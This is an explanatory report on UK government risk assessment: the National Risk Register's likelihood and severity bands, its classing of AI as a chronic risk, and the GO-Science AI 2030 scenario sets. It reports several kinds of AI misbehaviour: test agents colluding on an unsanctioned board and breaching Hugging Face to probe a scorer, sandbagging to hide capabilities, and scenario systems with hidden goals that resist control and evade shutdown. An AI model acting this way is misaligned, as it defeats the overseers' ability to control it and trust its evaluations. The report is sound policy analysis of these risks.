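# Ranking low-probability, high-severity scenarios in government risk assessment

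## How governments rate risks by likelihood and severity

In a national risk assessment, a government compares the emergencies that could strike the country, such as floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power failures. Officials write a scenario for each emergency and estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, so that planners can decide what to prepare for. The Netherlands and Switzerland plot national risks by likelihood and impact. The United Kingdom has published its version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. Governments and their advisers have recently begun to apply the same method to advanced artificial intelligence.

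The UK register is a good model because the government publishes its scales and most of its scores. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. It has 95 entries, of which 87 are standalone risks and 8 are linked scenarios.

The method is based on a definition of risk from safety engineering. In 1981, the American risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed that a risk has three parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as a scenario describing what can happen (s), the likelihood that it will happen (l), and its consequences (x). Each risk is a triplet ⟨s, l, x⟩, and the total risk a power station or a country faces is the set of all its triplets.

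Under Kaplan and Garrick's definition, someone has to specify which flood they mean before "the risk of flooding" counts as a risk. Floods in general have no single probability or death toll, because small, mostly harmless floods are much more common than enormous ones.

*Likelihood* is the chance that a stated scenario occurs at least once within a stated period. *Severity*, which UK documents call "impact", is the scale of harm if the scenario occurs. A *risk matrix* is a grid that places each risk by its likelihood and severity bands. Touzet and colleagues call the UK approach "semi-quantitative", meaning that officials attach numbers to partly qualitative judgements.

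### Choosing the scenario

For each entry, the government writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the example of a river flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Most river floods are much milder, though a worse one is conceivable. The scenario is meant to be demanding enough to be useful to planners without asking them to prepare for every imaginable extreme.

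The likelihood on the matrix is for this scenario, not for the hazard in general. A low likelihood beside "power outage", for example, refers to the loss of the whole national system, not to ordinary power cuts, which are common. Where versions of a risk would do substantially different harm or need different plans, the government gives each its own lettered entry, so coastal, river and surface-water flooding appear as 53a, 53b and 53c.

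Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which assesses it. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), once officials had agreed a scenario, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning unit, sent the department a spreadsheet with guidance. The department worked through the templates in order and filled in the likelihood and the harms. Every department used the same criteria, whatever the hazard.

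The register includes only acute risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that require an emergency response. The government assesses slow-moving chronic risks by a separate method.

### Likelihood

Departments estimate the chance of the scenario occurring within five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and natural hazards, and within two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, which can change much more quickly. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) introduced the five-year window, as officials judged that they could assess non-malicious risks with confidence over a longer period.

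The resulting percentage falls into one of five bands. Each boundary is five times the one before, so a risk scored 3 is roughly five times as likely as one scored 2.

| Score | Chance within the window | Yearly equivalent, five-year window | Yearly equivalent, two-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
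| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13.4% |

The yearly figures do not appear in the register. They are calculated by assuming that the chance is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. If *p* is the chance over *n* years, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). For a 25% chance over five years, that gives 1 − 0.75^0.2, or about 5.6%. The yearly chances of a cyber attack and a storm with the same score therefore differ by a factor of about two and a half.

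The government says the top band starts as low as 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely, so a scale with even steps from 0 to 100% would put nearly all of them at the bottom.

Departments assess non-malicious risks using data, modelling and expert analysis. An attack is harder to treat as a frequency because it depends on somebody deciding to carry it out. Assessors therefore weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their likely targets, then combine the three judgements into one percentage. They use the yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a standard vocabulary in which British intelligence analysts express probability. Anything up to 5% is a "remote chance", a phrase that covers the register's three lowest likelihood bands. The next range, 5–25%, is "highly unlikely", and a risk in that range scores 4 out of 5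 for likelihood on the register.

### Severity

A disaster does several kinds of harm at once, and the government scores seven of them:

- human welfare, which includes deaths, injuries, illness and the need for evacuation or shelter;
- essential services such as transport, healthcare, energy, water and telecommunications;
- the economy, including lost working hours;
- behaviour, meaning changes in what people do and the level of public outrage;
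- security, including the police, the armed forces and the borders;
- the environment;
- international order and the country's relations abroad.

Departments score each of the seven dimensions from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. They mainly count harm within the UK, even when the event happens overseas. The scores are then combined into one overall score from 1 to 5. The guide to the 2026 edition describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences", which suggests that a disaster can rate highly even if it causes severe harm in only one or two dimensions.

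Some of the indicators behind the scores have numerical bands. The bands below come from the January 2025 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* and match those in the 2023 edition.

| Score | Label | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
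| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

(The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.) The 2026 edition seems to keep the same scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new entry for a cyber attack on data infrastructure, rated "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Those are the upper limits of score 3 in the table.

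Like the likelihood scale, the severity scale is logarithmic. The upper limit of each band is about five times that of the band below for deaths, and about ten times for cost. This makes it possible to show a rail accident and a pandemic on the same chart, which would be difficult on a scale with even steps.

Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities, local bodies and government then challenge the draft scores. They correct and add to what the departments submitted, point out where the evidence is uncertain, and help to remove inconsistencies in the severity scores. For the 2023 edition, the government also set up review groups. Some covered a theme, such as cyber risks, while others examined one kind of harm, such as disruption to essential services, across many risks. A reviewer looking at one kind of harm could notice if a department had scored a week without trains as more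 severe when snow caused it than when a cyber attack did.

Each score also has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that might change the result. In the full register, each risk appears as a dot on its own small matrix, with lines extending from the dot to show the plausible range of likelihood and severity.

### A pandemic and a power failure on the matrix

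The pandemic is entry 56 in the 2026 register. Its scenario is an outbreak of "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a currently unidentified pathogen. Up to half the population develops symptoms, though the UK government says the real share could be higher or lower, and health and social care services face much higher demand for several years. Editions before 2023 assumed a disease resembling influenza, but after COVID-19 the government replaced this with a more general pandemic scenario.

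The scenario does not involve deliberate release of the pathogen, so the government assesses its likelihood over five years. It puts that likelihood at 5–25%, a score of 4, or about 1% to 5.6% a year by the arithmetic above.

In this scenario, up to 34 million of the UK's approximately 69 million people fall ill. Illness counts towards casualties, and the top casualty band begins just above 2,000, so the casualty indicator is at its maximum even without counting deaths, lost output or closed schools. The entry goes in the top row for severity, catastrophic, and in the fourth column.

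One other risk, the failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water, is in the same cell. The government moved it there in 2026 by raising its severity to 5, after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a commentary for business-continuity professionals, calls these two the most severe risks in the new edition.

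Entry 25a, the national power outage, also scores 5 for severity, but here the harm comes through the services that depend on electricity. In this scenario, the entire electricity transmission system fails. (A regional failure has its own entry, 25b.) Consumers without backup generators lose power instantly and without warning, and then water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications fail in quick succession. The Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, the entry in the 2023 register, explains that such a failure could severely disrupt all other critical systems, which makes it worse than a typical utility failure.

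Rating the likelihood takes more judgement, because Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power and so has no record from which to calculate a frequency. Other countries provide some evidence, and for the 2026 edition officials drew on the voltage surge that blacked out much of Spain and Portugal in 2025. They describe the likelihood as "low". In Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which has the same five likelihood bands, "low" means a chance of 0.2–1%. If the national guide uses the word the same way, the chance of a total failure is at most 1% over five years. The pandemic would then be two bands higher and, with each band five times as likely as the one below, about 25 times as likely as the outage.

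A planner can see from the national matrix that the two disasters have the same severity rating and that the pandemic is more likely. The matrix does not add the likelihood and severity scores together or put the risks in a numbered order. Staffordshire Resilience Forum goes further by sorting the cells of its own matrix into four classes: low, moderate, severe and critical.

### What the register is for

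The public register is the external version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Government departments use the classified assessment, as do local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other responders in each area. Since 2023 the register has had the same structure and method as the assessment, but it leaves out some material for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality. For some of the most sensitive risks, the government publishes only a group entry, such as "cyber attacks on infrastructure", and plots the group's average score. Readers therefore can't always work out the rating of a particular attack from the public matrix.

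Officials used to redo the classified assessment roughly every two years. They now revise individual risks as evidence comes in, then update the public edition. In 2025, they raised the likelihood of disruption to global oil trade routes from 2 to 3. In 2026, the government added seven risks and removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because the country relied less on that gas.

The Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. In its review of the method for the government, the Royal Academy of Engineering explained that departments and local forums use the underlying assessment to write response plans and build the capabilities those plans require.

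Much of that planning deliberately addresses consequences regardless of their cause. The government looks for a set of scenarios that together produce the main *common consequences*, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of a critical service, rather than trying to list every possible disaster. It then maintains general capabilities to deal with those consequences, including national stockpiles and expert response teams. These preparations may also help in an emergency that nobody listed. For example, a hospital that has tested its backup generators is better prepared for a grid failure, whether the cause is an accident or sabotage.

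Some preparation is specific to one entry in the register. According to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity system, the register classes a total shutdown of that system as a high-impact, low-probability risk. NESO aims to restore all national demand within five days of such a shutdown. To meet that target, it contracts with power stations that can start without drawing on the grid, at sites chosen for their position on the network, and so pays for equipment it may never use. It also has to show the energy regulator, Ofgem, how it will meet the standard. These duties are how NESO prepares for the risk in practice, although they come from a separate government rule, the Electricity System Restoration Standard, and not from the register.

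## Gradual and sudden risks: where AI is placed

The National Risk Register has no entry for artificial intelligence. It has entries for cyber attacks, pandemics and power failures, some of which AI could make more likely or more severe, but the government has published no likelihood or severity score for AI itself. This is because officials divide national risks into acute and chronic ones before scoring, put only the acute ones on the matrix, and class AI as chronic.

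An *acute risk* is a time-bound emergency, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A *chronic risk* is a continuing challenge that erodes the economy, national security or people's way of life over many years. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government lists climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI as examples of chronic risks.

The government removed chronic risks from the register in 2023. The Cabinet Office said this would make the register more usable for emergency planners, and that chronic risks needed a separate process. AI first appeared in the same edition. According to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023), officials described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute", but CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* (2023) reported that they had classed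 it as chronic. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned". By April 2026 Jones was the minister responsible for the register. The edition published that July still treated AI as chronic, and none of its seven new entries is about AI itself.

### What the government does instead of scoring

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* came out on 8 July 2025. The Cabinet Office wrote it with the Government Office for Science, and the government describes it as its first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks. It covers 26 risks in seven themes. AI comes under technology and cyber security, alongside the country's growing reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of a few global technology companies.

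The analysis contains no risk matrix. It says that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". It doesn't elaborate, but the definition of likelihood shows the difficulty. Climate change is already occurring, so the chance that it occurs in the next five years is 100%, which is no use to a planner. It is still uncertain how far it will go and what else it will make worse. Much the same is true of biased AI systems and AI-written disinformation.

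In place of scores, officials did three things for each risk:

- They gathered published evidence and had experts from government and universities challenge it.
- They used existing government scenarios, or held workshops, to consider how the risk might develop.
- They mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

The government also offers businesses and other organisations a workshop exercise. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. It selects the most challenging scenario, traces the consequences over periods of up to 20 years, and chooses three interventions. The government's example combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages. Ransomware designed by AI makes attacks more frequent and more severe, and firms try to hire more defenders, but there are too few. An exercise like this can help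 a firm find its weaknesses, but not decide whether to spend its next pound on ransomware defences or flood barriers, which is the kind of comparison the matrix is meant to help with.

The AI chapter focuses on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. It covers biased outputs, privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, and data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful data to a model's training material. It also notes that automation could reduce employment and therefore income tax revenue. The chapter links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and lists an AI arms race as a longer-term uncertainty.

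The chapter does not mention *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside human control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. Its closest remark is that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. The omission is odd because the government was already working on the problem. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has one team working on controlling AI systems and another on aligning them with human intentions, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. The government had also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. RAND's report came out in the same month as the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

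The analysis is also limited because it describes a single point in time. The government plans a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. Yet the AI chapter, citing a 2023 review, reports that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months.

### The answer of 25 February 2026

In February 2026, an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government reviews its scenarios to keep them the most appropriate for emergency planning, and that it had treated AI as a chronic risk. He neither promised an entry nor ruled one out, but added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has its own AI risk register, which covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" to the UK, including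 loss-of-control scenarios.

So officials have written the scenarios, the first of the three parts of a risk in Kaplan and Garrick's definition. Jarvis gave no likelihood or severity for them and did not say whether DSIT uses the same bands as the national register. Without that information, a local planner can't compare loss of control with a pandemic or a power failure.

At least one department does seem to be responsible for the risk. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Kanishka Narayan (2025), then a junior minister at the department (DSIT), said that lead departments own and manage the risks in the classified national assessment, and that DSIT handles those related to its work through its own risk management. DSIT also has a Central AI Risk Function, which coordinates work on AI risks with AISI.

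### What "gradual" can describe

"Gradual" and "sudden" can describe how quickly AI capabilities grow, how quickly the harm begins, or how quickly people must respond. Each of these can be fast while the others are slow, though they are easily confused.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI at first found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Growth like this can be both smooth and fast. If task length doubled every five months, it would grow about 28-fold over two years, the register's window for malicious risks, and about 4,100-fold over the five-year window for accidents. (These figures are simple extrapolations, 2^(24/5) and 2^(60/5), not forecasts.) A *take-off*,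 meaning a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities beyond current trends, would be even faster.

Slow growth can also end in an abrupt failure. Over several decades, businesses and public services came to depend on the same software. Then, in July 2024, a faulty security update crashed computers around the world within hours, although the software had not suddenly become more capable. The UK government drew on that outage for "digital resilience failure", a new acute risk in the 2026 register with a severity score of 4 and a likelihood of 5–25%. Reliance on digital platforms remains in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Conversely, AI could learn to do most office work within a year, while the damage to employment and tax revenue could take ten years to build up.

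The time available to respond depends on how early people notice a problem and whether they can still undo it. A storm does its damage in hours, but forecasters usually see it coming days ahead. By contrast, a developer might release a publicly downloadable model that turns out to be useful for designing a pathogen. Any attack might be months away, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model once the first person had copied it.

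The government distinguishes acute from chronic risks by how their harm begins. A chronic risk erodes something over years, while an acute risk is an event. Steady growth in AI capabilities is therefore not a reason to class AI as chronic. The chapter's examples of bias and job losses are better reasons, since their harm does build up gradually, but AI could also do other kinds of harm.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

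Loss of control over AI could happen suddenly or gradually, and some researchers treat these as separate risks. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) lists six catastrophic risks, including cyber offence, sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control. Chin includes sudden loss of control because AI companies already test their models for capabilities that could lead to it, and gradual loss of control because it has a distinct combination of characteristics and researchers increasingly regard it as a credible threat.

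Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- intent, or whether anyone means to do harm;
- competency, or whether the harm comes from an AI system succeeding at something or failing at it;
- entity, or whether humans, AI systems or both are the source;
- polarity, or whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting;
- linearity, or whether the causes form a simple chain or involve feedback loops and cascades;
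- reach, or whether the harm spreads beyond the people directly involved;
- order, or whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Speed isn't on the list, which suggests that the two kinds of loss of control differ mainly in how they happen. This is consistent with Chin's practical advice, which is to use traditional risk management for simple causal chains and systems-based methods where there are feedback loops.

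The House of Lords Library briefing uses a different distinction, from the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising AI systems properly. The systems' decisions may be too fast or complex to follow, people may trust the systems too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can oversee. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, either because somebody designed it to or because its goals conflict with what its developers intended.

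In many cases, passive loss of control is gradual and active loss of control is sudden, but there are exceptions. Passive loss of control can end suddenly if a company hands over more of its operations to AI each year and finds out only when the system fails that none of its staff can run things by hand. In an active case, an AI system might deliberately do badly on tests to hide what it can do, and this could go on for a long time before anyone noticed.

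In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, grades loss of control by how severe it is and how long it lasts, not by how fast it happens. The mildest degree is *deviation*, in which a system does something unintended but causes limited harm. *Bounded* loss of control is severe, but people can still contain it. *Strict* loss of control is severe and lasting, with no clear way to regain control.

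These degrees would fit the register better than a division into sudden and gradual risks, because severity is already one axis of the matrix and departments already consider duration when they score it. The government could also give each degree its own lettered entry, as it does for the different kinds of flood.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides a real test case for the division between acute and chronic risks. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the AI agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the agents gained access to the company's production database, which supports its live service.

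METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The attack lasted three days, though the abilities behind it had developed over years.

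This breach was acute in form, because it was a discrete, time-bound event that called for an urgent response. It was far less severe than the risks the register is meant to cover. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament about a series of such incidents that summer and mentioned no deaths, injuries or loss of public services. The lowest band on the register's economic scale begins at millions of pounds, and departments mainly count harm within the UK. In Apollo's terms, the breach looks like a deviation, since OpenAI was able to contain the agents.

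Narayan pointed out that all of the summer's incidents began in testing or development environments, some with deliberately weakened safeguards. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as set, and some models had been told that they were in a simulation. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the incidents as a national emergency. Narayan also said that existing good practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. That is somewhat reassuring, but less so because he also said that every affected organisation had met its jurisdiction's cyber security standards.

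The Hugging Face breach is also hard to score because it was an attack that no person intended. Assessors score malicious attacks over two years, partly on the attackers' intent, and accidents over five. If officials called the breach malicious, they would have to assess the intent of software. Calling it an accident would mean using the five-year window, even though AI changes quickly and assessors use the shorter window for malicious threats because those change quickly too.

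How officials label a risk could change its likelihood score, because the label determines the period assessed. A serious breakout with a 2% chance of happening each year has a 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, chance of happening over two years, which scores 3. Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which scores 4.

### Whether AI needs its own entry

The government defends the present arrangement on the grounds that AI does most of its acute harm through events that already have entries. A hospital without working computers needs the same help whether a person or an AI system wrote the malicious code. With a separate AI entry, assessors might count the same attack twice. The UK government also requires the owner of each acute risk to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in it and make it worse. According to the guide, AI can automate the launch of a cyber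 attack, making it faster and lowering the barrier to entry. Defence Online (2026) likewise links the July update to AI's effect on the sophistication and spread of cyber attacks.

Events later in 2026 partly support this argument. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that when a cyber attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions in November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers had used AI tools. ITPro adds that organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the centre has advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. In threats like these, people use AI to do something the register already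 covers, and the two-year warning matches the register's window for malicious risks.

One drawback is that the public can't see how much AI adds. A likelihood score of 4 covers anything from 5% to 25%, so AI could quadruple the chance of a cyber attack from 6% to 24% without changing the score. The register also gives only an average score for some groups of cyber attacks.

Calls for AI to appear among the acute risks go back to 2023, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected to its absence in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. Its examples were accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation that AI makes worse. These don't quite show that AI needs its own entry, because risk owners could deal with the accidents and cyber attacks under existing entries.

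A better argument is that some AI incidents need a different response. In April 2026, Berry (2026) and three other MPs made a similar point about foreign governments interfering with digital systems on which the UK depends. In a letter to Darren Jones and the chairs of two parliamentary committees, they complained that the government had classed this dependence as a chronic risk, although a foreign state cutting off a service would be a specific, acute event. They added that the existing cyber attack entries were no substitute, because a backup can keep a service going after sanctions only if it doesn't rely on technology from the country that imposed them.

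Autonomous agents might also call for special preparations. After an ordinary ransomware attack, a hospital can isolate its machines and restore its files. If hundreds of agents were coordinating an attack, somebody might also have to shut down the computers running them, which could be in another country. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the Cabinet Office in September 2026 rejected calls for a last-resort power to switch off autonomous models, arguing that blocking access in the UK wouldn't stop anyone developing or misusing them elsewhere. Even if that is right, emergency planners would need to know that they can't count on being able to switch the models off.

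The government seems to accept that such an incident would be unusual. In the Cabinet Office's October 2026 press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, officials warn that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments normally prepare for, and that responding will take new expertise and capabilities. Narayan had already announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to agent incidents. The government is thus preparing to respond to a kind of incident that its public register of emergencies leaves out.

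Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that the October announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. A register entry would give planners outside central government a scenario to work from and some idea of what they would need to respond, but it would not supply what Polo said was missing.

Officials might reply that any likelihood they gave would be little better than a guess. The House of Lords Library briefing, written before the summer's incidents, reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. But the register includes a national power outage, which has never happened in Great Britain, and it has confidence ratings for weak evidence. A power outage is easier to assess than loss of control, because engineers know how a grid fails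 and have seen it happen in other countries. Still, The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes an Australian study in which 64 experts used the UK method to assess five AI threats, including people's reliance on unreliable agents.

The government could also split AI risks between the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and the register, as it has done with digital technology. Bias, job losses and growing dependence on AI would stay in the analysis, and the register would gain an acute scenario in which autonomous agents disrupt an essential service. Officials would have to classify that scenario as an attack or an accident before scoring it.

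## Scenario sets that give no likelihoods

To put an AI scenario on the National Risk Register, officials would have to estimate how likely it is. The government can also plan for AI without this estimate by using a *scenario set*, which is several contrasting accounts of the future written to test plans. Officials ask how well a plan would work in each future, without deciding which one to expect.

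The UK has published two sets of scenarios about AI in 2030, both from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and departments on scientific evidence. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains the first, which GO-Science put together quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated that set on 15 June 2026, a month before the new register came out.

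### From 32 combinations to five stories

In 2023, the team began with 27 questions that mattered for the future of AI but that nobody could answer with confidence, such as how well AI systems would understand the physical world. It grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*: how capable AI is, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed.

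For each uncertainty, the team wrote down two extreme outcomes for 2030. Safety systems might keep pace with AI, for example, or fall behind. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that were incoherent or especially implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a full story for each. (This kind of sifting is known as *morphological analysis*.)

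In one of the five scenarios, AI disappoints its investors, and in another it disrupts the workforce. In a third, criminals and hostile states have many moderately capable systems. A fourth features powerful, unpredictable open-source software. In the last, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", one system has become so generally capable that nobody can test it for every use.

To be chosen, a scenario had to be plausible, meaning that the experts generally felt it could happen, but beyond that a likely future had no advantage over an unlikely one. The experts sometimes disagreed about what was plausible, as they did with "Knife Edge", which GO-Science kept. Some thought such a future couldn't happen by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to be worth planning for.

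The 2026 set uses the same method with new evidence. It has six uncertainties, because GO-Science now separates the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it. The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most humans at most cognitive tasks if progress continues at its current rate, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks if progress takes off. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

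| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Model access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

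These scores are relative to what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially more capable than today's. A high score can be undesirable, as with job displacement, where a 5 means AI mainly replaces workers instead of helping them.

In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. The United States and China are in an arms race, and developers neglect safety to stay ahead. The leading system has hidden goals that it acquired during training, including resisting human control. Its operators dismiss the warning signs and give it control of critical systems.

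### Why the 2026 report leaves likelihoods out

GO-Science says estimating each scenario's likelihood is outside the report's scope. It doesn't give a reason there, but its general account of scenarios suggests several.

One reason for not giving likelihoods is that scenarios are for *deep uncertainty*, where people don't know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities. GO-Science contrasts this with risk and argues that uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". An official assessing floods can look up a century of river levels, but there is no such record of AI take-offs.

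The scenarios also overlap. The future will contain elements of each, and could start as one and turn into another. Probabilities for five overlapping scenarios needn't add up to 100%, and it would be hard to say afterwards which had come true.

Finally, both sets assume that the UK government makes no new policy, so that departments can use them to test policies. GO-Science said in its report on the first set that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030, so each scenario, taken literally, has a likelihood close to zero.

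These are good reasons not to put a percentage on a whole story. Every added detail makes a story less probable, even if it makes it more vivid. Suppose, for illustration, that a take-off has a 10% chance and that security fails in 60% of take-offs. The chance of both is then 6%, and adding the arms race or the mass unemployment lowers it further.

The reasons against giving likelihoods are weaker for the three trajectories. By 2030, progress will have slowed, continued or taken off, and an expert could divide 100% among those outcomes. The assumption of no new policy also matters less, because UK policy probably has less influence on the worldwide pace of AI development than on how much harm AI does in Britain. Data are still missing, but officials score the likelihood of a national power outage despite the same problem.

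### Take-off and weak security come together

Take-Off is the only scenario in which progress accelerates. It also has the lowest security score in the set and shares the lowest score for cooperation. Because it differs from every other scenario in several ways at once, a planner comparing them can't tell how much of the danger comes from speed and how much from poor safety. To separate the two, the set would also need a scenario in which AI takes off and people keep it under control, and another in which progress merely continues but security collapses.

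This would matter to a minister choosing between paying for more safety research and pressing for international limits on the pace of AI development. The research looks like the better choice if a secure take-off would be fairly safe, but the limits do if rapid development is dangerous even with good security.

GO-Science has a reason for the pairing. It notes in its evidence annex that safety measures tend to lag behind capabilities, and may lag further the faster capabilities improve. A future that combines fast progress with effective safety measures could therefore be one of the implausible combinations that the method is meant to remove. But this is a judgement about likelihood, and the set relies on it without indicating how strong it is.

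The slower scenarios are more informative because one of them, Open Frontier, includes loss of control even though progress slows and there is no take-off. It has the same capability score as Slow Burn, but its security score is 2 and Slow Burn's is 4. In Open Frontier, anyone can download AI models nearly as good as the best commercial ones, and criminals and states use AI to launch frequent cyber attacks. Operators also sometimes lose control of AI systems, which have caused service outages, accumulated resources and evaded shutdown. The comparison with Slow Burn is imperfect, since access and adoption differ too, but it gives planners a reason to consider loss of control in slower futures as well as the fastest one.

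Take-Off would also be hard to score for severity. The AI system controls critical infrastructure by 2030, but "devastating harms" appear only as a possibility in an outlook to 2040. To score the scenario for the register, officials would have to add an event with deaths, casualties and costs.

### Testing a plan against the set

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In *backcasting*, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In *stress testing*, they test a policy against all five scenarios to find out where it fails, who would lose from it and what they could change now. In the third exercise, they add a shock, such as government-approved safety checks failing because nobody can test a general-purpose system for every use. GO-Science says shocks are for events of low probability and high impact, but doesn't say how low or how high.

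Stress testing is most useful when an action helps in every scenario. In the 2023 report, GO-Science listed three "low regret" areas for policy: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and working with other countries. Officials can justify these without knowing which future is coming. The decision is harder when an action helps a great deal in one scenario and wastes money in the other four. A stress test shows where the plan would fail without that action, but whether to pay for it depends partly on how likely that scenario is.

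In a case study in the 2026 report, the Department of Health and Social Care says it used only three of the scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because they all assume advanced AI. It treated high capability as a baseline because it considered the important question to be how the UK would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist.

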